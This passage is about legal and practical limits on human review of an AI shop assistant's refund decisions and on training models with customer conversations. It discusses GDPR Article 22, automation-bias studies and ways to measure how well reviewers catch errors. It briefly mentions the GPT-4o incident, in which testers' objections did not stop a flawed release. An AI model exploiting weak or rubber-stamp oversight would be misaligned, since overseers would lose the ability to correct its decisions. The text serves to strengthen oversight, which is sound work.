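It is less clear whether a refused refund counts. The sum may be small, but a customer with a faulty kettle has a legal right to a remedy. The shop can avoid the question by letting the assistant approve refunds on its own and sending every proposed refusal to an employee, which also costs less than having employees review every decision.

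An employee who reviews an automated output has to make a real decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't meet that standard. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies planning oversight under the AI Act can take cues from this older rule.

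In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a separate bill from the one that postponed the AI Act's deadlines. A company should check the current wording before relying on any of the article's exceptions.

### Permission to train on customers' conversations

A customer writes to a shop about a broken kettle so that the shop can deal with the problem. Training a model on that message is another purpose, and if the message contains personal data, the shop needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for that training. The same applies to a thumbs-up linked to a customer's account.

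Businesses that train models on customer data usually rely on consent or "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. To use legitimate interests, the business has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that customers' interests and rights do not outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, confirmed that companies can use this basis to develop AI models if they pass all three parts of the test. Customers must know about the training and can object to it. Using health information requires stronger grounds, usually explicit consent. Such information turns up even in support messages, for example when a customer writes that a burn from a faulty kettle needed treatment.

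Removing names and addresses helps, but an unusual story can still identify its author. Deleting a message from the archive also may not remove its influence on a model the shop has already trained. The shop should record the source of each training example and the basis for using it, so that it can leave out objectors' messages the next time it trains a model. These concerns limit the earlier advice to keep old labels for future reward models. If a company trained a model on data unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete the data and, in serious cases, the model.

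The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, but a company can still break the law by misleading its customers. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission warned that quietly changing terms of service to permit AI training on existing customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. A shop that uses a supplier's model should also check whether its contract lets the supplier train on the shop's conversations, because permission for the shop to use a message does not automatically extend to the supplier.

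### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Oversight can be ineffective even when the law requires it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

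Adding a reviewer can even make results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help on tasks where people alone were more accurate than the AI. At the shop, staff are most likely to improve the assistant's answers when they have information it lacks, such as what the kettle's maker said on the phone. If they have only the text that the assistant was given, they may mostly replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

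Reviewers also need time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after a program had flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account. An employee at the shop who receives 600 proposed refunds in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If it takes 90 seconds to open the order and check the date, the employee will have to approve many unread.

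Before the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI's testers had enough time and knowledge to notice that something was wrong, but their objection did not stop the release. Reviewers need the power to refuse approval. A manager who measures them by how many cases they clear takes away some of that power, because each refusal takes up their time and a wrong approval may never be discovered.

The AI Act addresses automation bias mainly by requiring providers to make overseers aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that this is enough, since the bias also depends on a system's design and where people use it. Changing the order of work may help more than a warning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI suggestion, for example by having them decide first. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than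 when each suggestion came with only an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its review screen by staff ratings might pick a less effective one.

If staff decided every case before seeing the assistant's proposal, the shop would lose most of the savings from automation. It could have them do this for a random sample, perhaps the one it already draws for audits, and show them the proposal immediately in the other cases.

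It can also measure how well reviewers do. Suppose the shop mixes 50 deliberately wrong refund proposals into a month's queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from being paid, and staff catch 30. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from 45% to 74%. The shop's 2.5% threshold, for a $1 check and a $40 mistake, assumed that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch 60%, a check is worth its cost only when the chance of a mistake is above 4.2%. If giving staff fewer cases and more time raised their catch rate to 90%, the threshold would fall to 2.8%, provided that each check still cost about the same.
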